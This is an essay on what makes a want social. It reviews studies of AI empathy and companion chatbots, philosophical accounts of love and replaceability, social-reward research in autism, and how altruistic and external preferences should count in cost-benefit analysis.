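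Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, independently varied who wrote a message and who people were told wrote it. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed the author was an AI. The two effects were about the same size. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and humans when they were told the true author.

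People usually choose whom to confide in. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three studies, participants repeatedly imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father just after he had died, and chose between a reply from a human and one from an AI. They then read and rated a reply that really came from the source they had chosen. In the fourth study, participants described events from their own lives, and online strangers or ChatGPT wrote back.

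| Study | Participants | Share of choices that went to a human | AI's lead in the ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering, with human replies by student assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| The same, with undergraduates as participants | 196 | 58% | 0.84 |
| Imagined good and bad events, with human replies chosen for quality | 195 | 62% | 0.21 |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

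The ratings in the first row are for the reply as a whole, and those in the other rows are for how heard it made people feel. In every study, people tended to choose the source whose replies they liked less.

On the provision view, choosing the human replies was a mistake. Perhaps people expected the machine's replies to be cold, and would have chosen them more often had they known better. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a general distrust of algorithms could also explain the choices. But people may want a human to respond to them, and not only the feeling that a response produces. The AI's replies did not reliably seem more authentic than the better human replies, or make people feel more connected to the responder. The preference for humans was fairly weak, and about a quarter of participants in the first and last studies mostly chose the AI.

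*The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier report on Rubin's research, describes a more surprising preference. Participants could get an AI's reply immediately or wait for a person's. Some, 40% according to Nautilus, said they would wait up to two years. In another study, people were willing to wait just as long for someone who would only read about their experience and not reply. A silent reader offers no advice or kind words, so it is hard to say what benefit these participants were waiting for, unless it was knowing that someone had read their story. But it is easy to say one would wait two years, and far fewer people might actually do it.

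People sometimes prefer a listener who has no attitudes towards them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 people, on support after small slights such as a rude remark. People who believed the listener was an AI worried less about what it thought of them, and this improved how they felt. They may have believed that nobody was there to think them foolish, though that belief would also mean that nobody was there to feel sorry for them.

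A hedonist can accept all these results. In Rubin's studies a machine wrote every reply, so the people who felt best were those the researchers had fooled, and their extra pleasure came from their false belief. The experiments changed what people believed while the facts stayed the same. Nozick and Kagan instead changed the facts and kept the beliefs the same, and only that kind of comparison can distinguish wanting somebody to care from wanting the pleasure of thinking that somebody does. Researchers could come closer to it by explaining the deception beforehand and offering people a choice. They could have truthful labels, or they could have every reply seem to come from a person, with a guarantee that they would forget having agreed to this.

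### Chatbots as company

If a machine can relieve loneliness, it may be a substitute for company. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to an app that offers an artificial friend reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much it would help, which supports the idea that people who avoid machines are partly mistaken. The app helped largely by making people feel heard.

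In a longer study, loneliness also fell over a week of use. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the chatbot remembered the last 40 messages and paused as if it were typing. The loneliest people benefited most, though the benefit was temporary.

This is good evidence that conversation can make people less lonely without a person on the other end, but weaker evidence that the conversation gives them what they want. A painkiller can relieve a toothache while the patient still wants a dentist. The same doubt applies to the soft cloth that partly satisfied isolated mice. The comparison with "another person" also sets a low standard, because it used a short chat arranged by researchers rather than an evening with an old friend.

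Some of these differences can appear within a month. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with about a thousand people, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, as Cave's *Do AI companions help with loneliness?* reports. But the researchers assigned only the kind of conversation and let people choose how long to chat, so those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. Zhao and her colleagues also found lower well-being among people who used companions on Character.AI, a chatbot service, but Zhao points out that this survey shows only a correlation. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes mixed results in earlier research, with less loneliness and better coping in some studies and overdependence in others.

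A future trial could assign people to use a companion app a lot or a little for a year, and record how often they see friends and how lonely they feel. Someone who sees her friends less and is content may have found a substitute for them. If she sees them less and becomes lonelier, the app has probably distracted her from looking for what she wants.

### Trading up

Another person is a much better substitute for Ben than a chatbot is. Suppose Ana loves Ben because he is funny and patient, and then she meets Carl, who is funnier and more patient. If Ben's qualities are her reason for loving him, she seems to have a stronger reason to love Carl. Philosophers call this the problem of trading up, and it is a sharper form of the difficulty with Aristotle's friendships of character.

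In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny answers that Ana's reason for loving Ben is their relationship, including the history they share. Carl may be funnier, but he did not sit up with her on the night her father died. A perfect duplicate of Ben didn't either, even if he seemed to remember doing it. Kolodny's answer also explains why love can outlast the qualities that started it. Ben may become dull and irritable with age, but he and Ana will still share that history.

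Nozick gave a different answer in the same book as his experience machine. He thought that two people in love come to share an identity, a "we", so someone who left her partner for a better one would destroy part of herself. This may describe marriages well, but it is too strong for most friendships, and people also seem reluctant to replace their friends.

Shared history can't be a sufficient reason for love, because people also share histories with bullies. Kolodny therefore needs the relationship to be worth valuing. But if we explain why Ana's relationship with Ben is worth valuing, we are likely to mention that he is kind and good company, and Carl may be too. Still, Ben's qualities can help make the relationship worth having without being all that Ana values in it. Unrequited love is another difficulty for the account, because there may be no relationship to value.

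A defender of the provision view can explain Ana's loyalty to Ben by what she would lose while starting again with Carl. Ben knows when to leave her alone, and Carl would have to learn. Suppose Ben is worth 8 a year to her, while Carl would be worth 4 a year for the first two years, as they got to know each other, and 9 a year after that. Over ten years, Ben's total is 8 × 10 = 80 and Carl's is 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80, so she gains nothing by switching. Over twenty years, Ben's total is 160 and Carl's is 2 × 4 + 18 × 9 = 170, so she should switch.

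If this account is right, people with more years ahead of them should be more willing to leave a partner. Young people probably do change partners more often than old people, but they usually have shorter histories to lose, so Kolodny could predict this as well. The imagined duplicate is a cleaner test, because he already knows everything Ben knows about Ana and she would not have to start again. If she would still refuse a duplicate who was also a slightly better cook, the burden of starting again does not explain her loyalty.

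People do replace one another to some extent, as Baumeister and Leary expected, but only after the new pair have had time to become close. In 1973 the sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished the loneliness of lacking a close attachment from that of lacking a circle of friends, and argued that friends don't cure the first kind or a spouse the second. So a new relationship may only be able to replace an old one of the same kind.

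A widow who has remarried happily may no longer be lonely, but she can still miss her first husband. This would be strange if she had wanted him only for close companionship. A man who wanted fish for dinner and got an equally good steak doesn't usually go on wanting the fish. Many widows look through old photographs and would refuse a drug that made them forget, which counts against the hedonist's explanation that the memories are painful and the widow wants the pain to stop. Baumeister and Leary can be right that another person will satisfy her need for companionship, even if she still wants her first husband and nobody can replace him.

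The following case combines the duplicate with the deceived businessman. Suppose Ben takes the job in Lisbon and is happy there, but leaves his duplicate next door without telling anyone. The duplicate is as fond of Ana as Ben was, and she never notices the difference. Her need for company is satisfied, her pleasure is the same as before, somebody really cares about her, and Ben is well. If she would object to this arrangement when told of it in advance, even if she were promised that she would forget, then she wants to spend her evenings with Ben himself.

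## Where the line between social and non-social wants can be drawn

Ana's wish to spend her evenings with Ben himself, not with a perfect duplicate, seems as social as a want can be. Her wish for a haircut is harder to classify, because a person cuts her hair but she would be just as happy with a machine that did it equally well. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have drawn the line between social and non-social wants in different places, so the same want can count as social under one definition and non-social under another.

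### Six tests

By C. D. Broad's test, a want is social if a person alone in the universe could not have it. The wishes to be loved, to outlive an enemy and to leave money to a grandchild all count as social. The test is inclusive, since it also counts a man's wish to own the most expensive car in his street, even if he has never spoken to his neighbours.

Psychologists who study social rewards more often use a source test, which counts a want as social if people supply what satisfies it. Stijovic and colleagues quote one definition of social rewards that covers rewards "that appear in social context" and another that covers positive experiences "which involve other people". They found that researchers had not agreed on what "social" adds to "reward" and had made little effort to do so. In the experiments they reviewed, which covered 42,118 people and animals, "social reward" could mean a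 photograph of an attractive face or two rats playing.

Two properties accounted for most of the variation. Stijovic and colleagues call them intimacy, which is the sensory richness of a reward, and immediacy, which is whether two individuals are observing and responding to each other at the same time. A photographed smile scores low on both, and dinner with a friend scores high. These scales help researchers compare experiments, but they don't measure how social a want is. A letter from a husband at sea scores low on both, yet his wife may want it far more than a chat with her hairdresser.

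Some researchers also reject Matyjek and colleagues' view that a smile is a social reward only if it seems directed at the person who sees it.

Economists usually apply a payoff test, which asks whether a person cares about what somebody else gets. In the models that Fehr and Charness review, the weight that Ana puts on another person's payoff can depend on whether she is behind or ahead. In a simple version, with π_A for Ana's payoff and π_B for the other person's, her utility is

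U_A = (1 − α)π_A + απ_B if Ana has less than the other person, and

U_A = (1 − β)π_A + βπ_B if she has at least as much.

The weights α and β can be negative. Suppose Ana has £10, a rival has £20, and α is −0.2. Her utility is 1.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 8. If the rival lost £5, her utility would rise to 9, so she would pay up to about 83p to cause that loss. Spite is therefore a social preference, unlike a love of praise, which puts no weight on what other people have.

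Another test is whether a want depends on what other people think or intend. It comes from psychological game theory, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) review in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*. In ordinary game theory, how much a player likes the outcome depends on what everybody did, but in psychological game theory it can also depend on what somebody believes.

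One of their examples is a traveller who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than he expects. Suppose Ana has €20 and thinks the driver expects €5. If she tips t, her utility is

(20 − t) − θ × (the amount by which t falls short of 5),

where θ measures how much guilt bothers her. If θ is 2, a tip of €5 gives her 15, a tip of €3 gives her 17 − 2 × 2 = 13, and a tip of €7 also gives her 13. She therefore tips exactly what she thinks he expects. In a country where drivers expect nothing, she would tip nothing, however poor the driver was.

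Real guilt seems to be more selective. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremnitzer in which chance raised or lowered what one player could expect from another. Players shared more when their partner expected more, but only if they had made a promise.

Concern for other people's opinions can affect behaviour even when those opinions have no consequences. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a game in which a man rolls a die in private and receives as many euros as he reports, except that a six pays nothing. He dislikes being thought a cheat. If observers expected everybody to report honestly, he could claim a five without arousing suspicion. If they expected everybody to claim a five regardless of the roll, they would assume that he had exaggerated by 2.5 euros on average. Suppose he dislikes each euro of suspected exaggeration as much as losing 3 euros.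 Claiming a five would then be worth 5 − 3 × 2.5 = −2.5 to him, and he would do better to report a six and get nothing. The model therefore predicts some lying, but not as much as possible. If observers could see the die, the same man would always tell the truth.

Psychological game theory also covers feelings that don't depend on other people, such as anxiety about one's savings. To identify social wants, we have to restrict the test to what others think or intend.

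In 1971 the psychologist Uriel Foa divided what people give each other into love, status, information, money, goods and services, and ranked these by how much their value depends on who gives them. Love depends on the giver most and money least. Services and status are closer to love, and goods and information are closer to money. The scale suggests judging how social a want is by how much it matters who provides the thing wanted, which makes being social a matter of degree. *Understanding Status as a Social Resource* (2014) applies the scale to respect, which is worth more from a group one admires.

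The last test concerns the content of a want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what makes a desire self-regarding is controversial, although a desire for one's own pleasure clearly is self-regarding and a desire for others' welfare clearly isn't. A strict way to draw the line is to call a want social only if part of what the person wants is for someone else to want something. Suppose Ana invites Ben to dinner, and he comes because his doctor told him to eat with other people. If Ana wants only his company, she should be satisfied even after she finds out why he came, but if she wants him to want to come, she will be disappointed.

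### Eight wants compared

The table applies the six tests to eight wants. In each case, the person wants the thing for itself. The customer at the hairdresser's wants shorter hair, the massage client wants looser muscles, and the actor with the recording wants only to hear the sound.

| What the person wants | Impossible for someone alone in the world? | Do people supply it? | Is it about what others get? | Is it about what others think or intend? | Does it matter who provides it? | Does it include another's want? |
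|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A haircut | No | Yes | No | No | A little | No |
| A massage | No | Yes | No | No | Somewhat | No |
| A stranger's smile | Depends | Yes | No | Depends | A little | Depends |
| A boss's praise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A lot | No |
| A partner's affection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Completely | Yes |
| A child's welfare after one's death | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
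| A rival's failure | Yes | No | Yes | Only if it is revenge | No | Usually |
| Recorded applause | No | Only originally | No | No | No | No |

None of these wants passes both the source test and the payoff test, so none is "social" in both the psychologist's sense and the economist's.

The source test is too broad for most purposes, because people supply nearly everything that other people buy. Nobody calls a haircut a social reward, so researchers must be relying on some further condition. Requiring that somebody direct the reward at the recipient would not exclude the haircut, since a hairdresser cuts a particular customer's hair on purpose. Researchers would also have to require that the customer care about the hairdresser's attitude, which would turn the source test into a test of what others think.

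A massage is difficult to classify because two clients can buy the same thing for different reasons. One wants only looser muscles and would be happy with a massage chair. The other lives alone and wants somebody to touch her, so her want could be social on Broad's test as well. Both care who gives the massage, since even the first would probably refuse one from her boss. The provider test can therefore detect embarrassment as well as attachment.

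Foa's scale also misses the parent's want, because it measures whether people care who gives, not whether they care who receives. A mother who hopes that, after her own death, her daughter will do well doesn't mind who looks after the girl, as long as they do it well, but it matters very much to her that the girl is her daughter. The scale also misses the want for a rival to fail. An ambitious violinist may not care who beats her rival to a place in the orchestra, but she wants that particular rival to lose.

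An employee's want for her boss's praise fails the payoff test because she can want it without caring what the boss gets. It also fails the content test because she wants the boss to have a good opinion of her, not to have a particular desire. Yet her want seems more social than a want for a haircut. *Understanding Status as a Social Resource* suggests that people may be more upset, and see more unfairness, when they are denied symbolic forms of status than when denied concrete ones. If so, employers cannot always make up for a lack of respect with money.

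Experiments can separate a concern for payoffs from a concern for intentions. Fehr and Charness describe a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer offers a responder a split of ten units of money. When the proposer could have offered an equal split but kept eight and offered two, 44% of responders refused, which left both players with nothing. When eight and two was the only split available, 18% refused. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the difference of 26 percentage points must be due to what the proposer could have done instead. But the 18% who refused when the proposer had no choice seem to have disliked the split itself.

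A field experiment by Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe supports a similar point about gifts. They hired people for three hours at a wage of €12 and surprised some with €7 more and others with a thermos bottle worth €7. Productivity was 25% higher with the bottle than without a bonus, but only 5% higher with the cash. Fehr and Charness think that workers probably saw the bottle as a kinder gesture, though the experiment did not measure this. The two bonuses are alike on the source and payoff tests, so neither test would have predicted the difference.

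Recorded applause is the least social want in the table, but only because the actor wants nothing except the sound. If he plays a recording of his own first night, he may be enjoying the fact that four hundred people once admired him, and then his want is about what others thought. Similarly, a person in a laboratory may want to see a photographed smile for its own sake or for what it suggests someone else thought.

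### Autism and the want for friends

The choice of test matters in research on autism. Autistic children tend to look at people less than other children do, and respond less when somebody tries to share attention with them, for instance by pointing at something. In *Social motivation, reward and the roots of autism*, Schultz and his colleagues Gregor Kohls and Coralie Chevallier attribute this to weak social motivation. In their account, differences in the brain's reward system make social experiences less attractive to an autistic child from early in life, so the child pays less attention to people and gets less practice with them. Skills that other children pick up from experience, such as recognising faces and working out what somebody is thinking, then develop less well, which makes social life harder and leaves fewer chances to learn.

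The brain evidence available at the time suggested that autistic people differed more in wanting rewards than in liking them. The most consistent finding was that they had less activity in the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, while waiting for a reward. The difference was less consistent when they received it.

Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar replied in 2019 that researchers had mistaken unusual behaviour for a lack of interest. Many autistic people say they want friends and feel lonely without them. Some say they avoid eye contact because it is unpleasant or makes it hard to listen. A child who looks at the floor while her grandmother talks may be trying to listen.

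A defender of the social motivation account can accept these reports. Someone can want friends in general but feel little pull towards the person in front of them, just as someone can sincerely want to be fit but rarely feel like going for a run. The people who describe their wish for friends also may not represent all autistic people, since some cannot easily answer such questions. But then researchers cannot infer from brain scans showing a weak pull towards a face that the wish for friends is weak.

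Schultz and his colleagues acknowledged several problems with their evidence. Most experiments used still photographs, such as a smiling face, which the researchers admitted are "probably hard to get too excited about". Autistic people's responses to money seemed weaker in the same way as their responses to social rewards. A child who looks at trains instead of people may find trains unusually interesting rather than people unusually dull. About half of autistic people also have anxiety, which could keep them away from company they want.

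Later evidence has weakened the claim that the difference is specifically social. Bojkovska (2025), in *Understanding Social Reward*, describes a 2018 meta-analysis by Caitlin Clements and colleagues, which found that autistic people's brains responded atypically to both social and non-social rewards. Clements and colleagues attributed some of the variation in results to the variety of social stimuli researchers had used. Bojkovska's own review of human experiments, which was not limited to autism, found that few used familiar people or real interaction.

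These experiments use a loose version of the source test, since the smile comes from a stranger who is not smiling at the participant. A want for friends is social in other ways, because it matters who the friend is and what the friend thinks of you. A weak response to a stranger's photograph is therefore poor evidence about whether someone, autistic or not, wants friends.

A better experiment would measure how hard autistic and non-autistic people work for four rewards: a stranger's photographed smile, a live call with a friend, money, and time with a favourite hobby. If autistic participants worked less only for the photograph, that would not support the idea that they are less interested in friends. If they worked less for all four, the difference would be in general motivation. The strongest evidence for the social motivation account would be if they worked less for the call but as hard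 as non-autistic participants for money and the hobby. Even then, researchers would need to check that the call didn't make them anxious.

The answer affects what kind of help people get. Schultz and his colleagues suggest that if weak motivation comes first, treatment should aim to make social experiences more rewarding instead of teaching separate skills. That would be a poor plan for a teenager who already longs for friends but finds the school canteen unbearably loud, and who might benefit more from a quiet room and a chess club. Current evidence supports a difference in how some autistic people respond to rewards in general, but it does not show that autistic people typically don't want friends.

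### Choosing a test

The payoff test suits an economist who wants to predict donations or support for taxes on the rich, because these depend largely on how much people care about what others get. It would be of little use in explaining why people keep promises, apologise or dress like their colleagues, where it is better to consider what people believe others think of them. A psychologist can use the source test to decide which rewards to study, but should then check whether participants would be just as satisfied if no person were involved.

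Broad's test is the best place to start in deciding whether people want others or only what others provide. It includes kind, selfish and malicious wants, and excludes wants for things that merely happen to come from people. It cannot show whether one person can take another's place. The provider test is more useful for that, as long as we also ask whether it matters who receives the benefit. The content test is too strict for general use, since it excludes the wish for a boss's good opinion, but it captures an important feature of friendship and love, where people usually want the other person to want to be there.

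Ana's want for Ben's smile is social on the source test, because the smile comes from him. It isn't social on the payoff test unless she wants the smile only as a sign that he is recovering, in which case she really wants his recovery. On the other tests, the answer depends on what she would accept instead. If a photograph of any cheerful face would do, she wants a pleasant sight, and her want is no more social than a want for flowers. If somebody has to be smiling at her, but the postman would do as well as Ben, she wants another person's goodwill. If the smile has to be Ben's, and she would be disappointed to find him smiling at the football on the radio, she wants him in particular to be pleased with her. If she also wants him to have been hoping she would come, her want is social even on the content test.

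## How social wants should count in measures of welfare

Economists usually judge a project by adding up what it is worth to each person it affects and subtracting what it costs. When people care about one another, the result depends on exactly what they want.

Suppose a builder offers Ben a new porch that is worth 10 to him but costs him 12, so he would lose 2. Ana cares about Ben's overall welfare at half weight, so the change in her welfare would be 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1, and their total would be −3. A careless analyst might ask Ana only how much she values Ben having a porch. She would answer 5, and he would calculate a total of 10 + 5 − 12 = +3. This total is wrong because it includes her concern for Ben's benefit but omits her concern for his cost.

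Now suppose Ana doesn't care how Ben is doing but enjoys his smile. If he would smile at her from the porch every morning, and she values this at 5, the total is again 10 + 5 − 12 = +3. This time it is a true gain, because Ana could pay Ben enough to leave them both better off. If she paid him 3, he would gain 1 and she would gain 2. Any payment between 2 and 5 would work.

The Ana who cares about Ben's welfare cannot do this. If she gave him 3, he would gain 1, which is worth 0.5 to her, so she would be 2.5 worse off.

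### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that an analyst should add up only what a project is worth to each person for his or her own sake, as long as people's concern for others respects what those others prefer. A working version, Bergstrom (2004), illustrates this with two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who could rent a bigger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study and Bob $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the extra room.

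If they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and so loses $25. Each also minds the other's loss at half weight, so their affection raises the loss to $37.50 each. Renting is a bad deal for them, even though the benefits seem to add up to $300, which is more than the rent.

Bergstrom describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If much of the difference comes from goodwill towards people who will also have to pay, a government that adds up the full amounts could approve projects that nearly everybody would regret.

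Paul Milgrom also held, in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), that private values are the right measure. Michael Hanemann objected that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. He is right, but the careless analyst's sum is still wrong, because Ana's concern for Ben includes a concern about his bill.

The result has conditions. The main one is what economists call pure altruism, which means that Ana's concern for Ben agrees with his own view of how well he is doing. If v_A and v_B stand for how well things go for Ana and Ben by their own private lights, her overall utility must have the form

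U_A = F(v_A, v_B),

where F rises with v_A and never falls when v_B rises. Then any project that could be financed so that somebody gains privately and nobody loses must be acceptable to everyone.

The reverse does not always hold. Suppose a mother is so much richer than her daughter that she values a pound in her daughter's hands as much as two in her own. A project costs the mother £10 and is worth £8 to the daughter. It fails on private values, since 8 − 10 = −2, yet the mother is ahead by 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 and the daughter by 8. But simply giving the daughter the £10 would put the mother ahead by 10, so the project looks good only because she has not yet made that gift.

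Bergstrom therefore considers starting points from which no transfer of money alone would benefit everyone. Under standard assumptions about preferences and costs, private values are then enough to determine whether a small increase or decrease in a public good could benefit everyone. But even then, a large project can fail a test based on private values although everyone would accept it.

Private values are hard to measure without also picking up sympathy. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) shows what can go wrong when a survey asks people whether everyone should pay a fixed sum for an improvement. In its example, the improvement is worth 198 to an altruist for her own sake and 394 to another person. Because she knows he would gain much more than he pays, she votes yes to any charge up to about 264. If the improvement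 is worth only about 132 to him, she votes no to any charge above 159, although it is still worth 198 to her.

They suggest telling people that each person will pay exactly what the improvement is worth to them. A pure altruist would then report only her private value, since nobody else would gain or lose. But people asked to name a sum may exaggerate or understate it to influence the decision. Bergstrom proposes asking people to ignore benefits to others. That should work for a study or a lounge, but it is unclear how Ana could do this if what she values is an evening with Ben.

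### Caring about one part of another person's life

Suppose Ben's money would buy better brakes instead of a porch, and the brakes are also worth 10 to him and cost 12. Ana wants him to be safe, whatever he thinks of the price, and she values his safety at 5. The total is now +3, which is a true gain. She can give him 3 towards the brakes, just as she could pay for the smile.

Economists call this kind of concern paternalistic. Bergstrom reports that Michael Jones-Lee found that when people care especially about others' safety, the right measure lies between the private values and the full altruistic ones. In this example, the answer depends on how much Ana also minds what Ben pays. If she gives him 2, he still pays 10 himself. If she gives that 10 a weight of 0.1, her net gain is 5 − 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 2. At a weight of 0.3 she gains nothing, and at 0.5 she loses 2.

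Oddly, this means that Ana's concern adds to the case for the brakes only if she overrides Ben's judgement that they aren't worth the money. If she respects his judgement, she wants nothing from the deal that he doesn't already want, whereas a paternalistic Ana has a want of her own and would pay for it. Whether a government should act on that want is a separate question, since she may be right that Ben underrates the risk, or she may just want to control his choices.

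### Preferences about what other people get

So far, Ben has both gained and paid. Suppose instead that his porch blocks the light to the kitchen of another neighbour, Dan. Ben gains 10 and Dan loses 12. Ana's fondness for Ben is worth 5, and she has no feelings about Dan. The total is again +3, so the project passes, but only because Ana likes Ben and nobody likes Dan. No set of payments could leave all three better off.

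Ronald Dworkin objected to sums like this in a 1976 essay about whether American law schools could consider race in admissions. It appeared in The New York Review of Books, and he included it in his book *Taking Rights Seriously* the following year. Some people defended such admissions policies, and others had defended segregation, by arguing that these policies satisfied more preferences overall. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern who else should have them. If officials count external preferences, a person's chances come to depend on the "respect or affection" others feel for him.

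Dworkin meant kind preferences as well as racist ones. Suppose a town of 100 people can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 want neither for themselves but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If the admirers' preferences count too, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from the preference of somebody who likes to see him swim.

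The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody has been counted twice, since each of the 55 people who prefer the pool has had one say. In Hart's view, leaving out the 15 would fail to treat people as equals. He also argued that the losers suffer because there are fewer of them, not because others think them less worthy.

Hart is right about the arithmetic. The flatmates' sum was wrong because it left out half of what each of them cared about, but the vote on the pool contains no such error. Dworkin's better complaint is that Dan suffers a loss he would have avoided if he had been more popular. Dworkin later pressed this point with an imaginary woman called Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. An official who satisfies the admirers gives Sarah the privilege that counting everybody equally was supposed to rule out.

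A rule that leaves out external preferences has to identify them first, and Dworkin admitted that this is sometimes impossible. A white student who wants white classmates has a personal preference, since he will sit beside them, but he may have it because he holds black people in contempt. Dworkin thought personal and external preferences could be so entangled that no practical test would separate them. He concluded that where prejudice is widespread, no argument from overall satisfaction can fairly justify a policy that puts the victims of that prejudice at a disadvantage. Friendly wants can be just as entangled. A woman may want a pool partly because she likes swimming and partly because her friends do, and she may never have asked herself which matters more.

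In the 1970s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that measures of social welfare should leave out hostile preferences such as malice, envy, resentment and sadism. He argued that concern for everyone's welfare rests on goodwill towards all, which can't require us to help one person hurt another. His proposal would exclude a person's wish to see a rival fail, even if they would pay for it, while still counting that person as a member of the community.

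This deals with spite, but it doesn't help Dan. Ana bears him no ill will, but she likes Ben better, and that is enough to leave Dan's kitchen in the dark. Harsanyi later excluded kind external preferences too. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses such exclusions as "laundering" preferences.

Leaving out kindness is less harsh than it seems. Ben's recovery still counts in full, because Ben wants it, and Ana can still spend her own money on him. But her affection doesn't give him a stronger claim on the council than an unpopular man with the same illness has.

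### Whose good a want serves

The same issue arises for one person. If we want to know how well Ana's life is going, should we include everything she wants?

The philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980 that if a person's good consists in getting what she most wants, nobody can knowingly sacrifice herself. A well-informed person who acts freely does what she most wants, all things considered, so her action must be good for her. On this view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends would be acting in his own interest.

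Ana's soup is a smaller example of the difficulty. When Ben was ill, her concern for him slightly outweighed the effort of making the soup. By the earlier sum, making it leaves her 1 better off if her good includes everything she wants, but 5 worse off if it includes only her own comfort, in which case she has made a small sacrifice. Calling it a sacrifice is surely natural if Ben never finds out who brought the soup and Ana never hears whether it helped.

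Overvold proposed counting toward a person's welfare only desires for states of affairs that could not exist at a given time unless the person existed then. Ana's wish to be free of pain would count, but her wish that Ben recover would not, because he could recover even if she didn't exist.

Overvold's rule excludes too much in some cases and too little in others. It excludes any desire about one's reputation after death, such as the one Smith attributed to Calas on the scaffold, though many people think a false conviction is bad for the man it disgraces. And it includes Ana's wish to be the one who saves Ben, since she must exist to save him. Two soldiers might die in the same way, one wanting his friends to live and the other wanting to save them himself. Under the rule, the second got something for himself. Perhaps he did, but it seems too little to make his death less of a sacrifice.

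Derek Parfit gave a related example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man meets a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, feels sympathy, and strongly wants her to be cured. They never meet again. Years later she is cured, and he never learns of it. Parfit thought it implausible that her cure makes his life go better. One answer he considered is to count only people's desires about their own lives.

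Parfit saw that the line is hard to place. In his example, an exiled father wants his children to do well but can never have news of them. If an avalanche kills one of them, his own life has not necessarily gone worse. But if his children's lives go badly because he brought them up badly, he has failed to be the good parent he wanted to be. A desire about somebody else can therefore also be a desire about what one has done with one's own life, and much of what people want from close relationships is like this.

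If only Ana's desires about her own life count towards her good, acting for her good may mean disregarding what she asks for. Suppose her employer offers her a reward and she asks him to spend the money on Ben's physiotherapy. An employer who cared only about her good in this narrow sense would send her to a spa instead, and she would be right to be annoyed. The narrow measure is the right one for adding up welfare across people, because Ben's physiotherapy already counts towards his welfare, but it is a bad guide to what Ana may do with her own reward.

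### Where the desire for affection belongs

These rules count pleasure in a smile, and most of them either leave out Ana's wish for Ben's recovery or count it only toward Ben's welfare. Her desire for his affection is harder to classify.

In cost-benefit analysis, her want for Ben to be fond of her belongs with her private values. She would have it even if his fondness did him no good, so it is not a concern for his welfare, which his own figures already cover. If paying towards his porch would make him fonder of her, and that extra fondness is worth 5 to her, the gain is as real as it was with the smile.

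Dworkin's distinction gives a less definite answer. BLTC Research's account of *Taking Rights Seriously* defines a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. Ben's affection is something Ana gets, but it is also something Ben feels, so her want for it appears to be both. It is probably best called personal, since she wants the affection for herself. But if she wants it from Ben rather than Dan because she looks down on Dan's family, her personal preference is entangled with an external one in the way that worried Dworkin.

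Harsanyi would include Ana's wish for Ben to love her, because wanting to be loved isn't hostile. He would have reason to leave out a jealous version of the wish, in which Ana also wants Ben to care for nobody else and is glad when his other friendships fail.

Overvold's rule, strictly applied, may exclude Ana's desire to be loved by Ben, because he can be fond of her after she is dead. That looks like a flaw in the rule, and a defender could fix it by describing her desire as one to be loved during her lifetime. The desire clearly counts under Parfit's restriction, since being loved by the people close to her is a fact about her own life. It would count even if she never learned whether Ben loved her, so the businessman whose family secretly despised him lacked something good for him. A hedonist would count only the pleasure of believing one is loved.

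### Whether warm glow is a benefit

When Ana gives Ben food, she may enjoy giving it. In James Andreoni's model, this enjoyment, called "warm glow", is part of the giver's utility, so an economist who adds up utilities in the ordinary way will include it. Peter Diamond argued in 2006 that a government deciding how to tax donations should leave warm glow out of its measure of social welfare, even if it helps explain why people give.

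An older version of the dispute concerns surveys about the environment. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, describes a study by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch in Vancouver. People asked only about better rescue equipment and staff said they would pay $123 on average. Others were first asked about a long list of environmental services that included preparing for disasters. They said they would pay $136 for the whole list, but allotted only $14 of it to rescue. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, which they could get from supporting almost any good cause.

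Economists working for Exxon after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill used this argument against such surveys. In 1993 an expert panel for the American government's ocean agency, NOAA, advised researchers to design surveys that "deflect" the warm glow.

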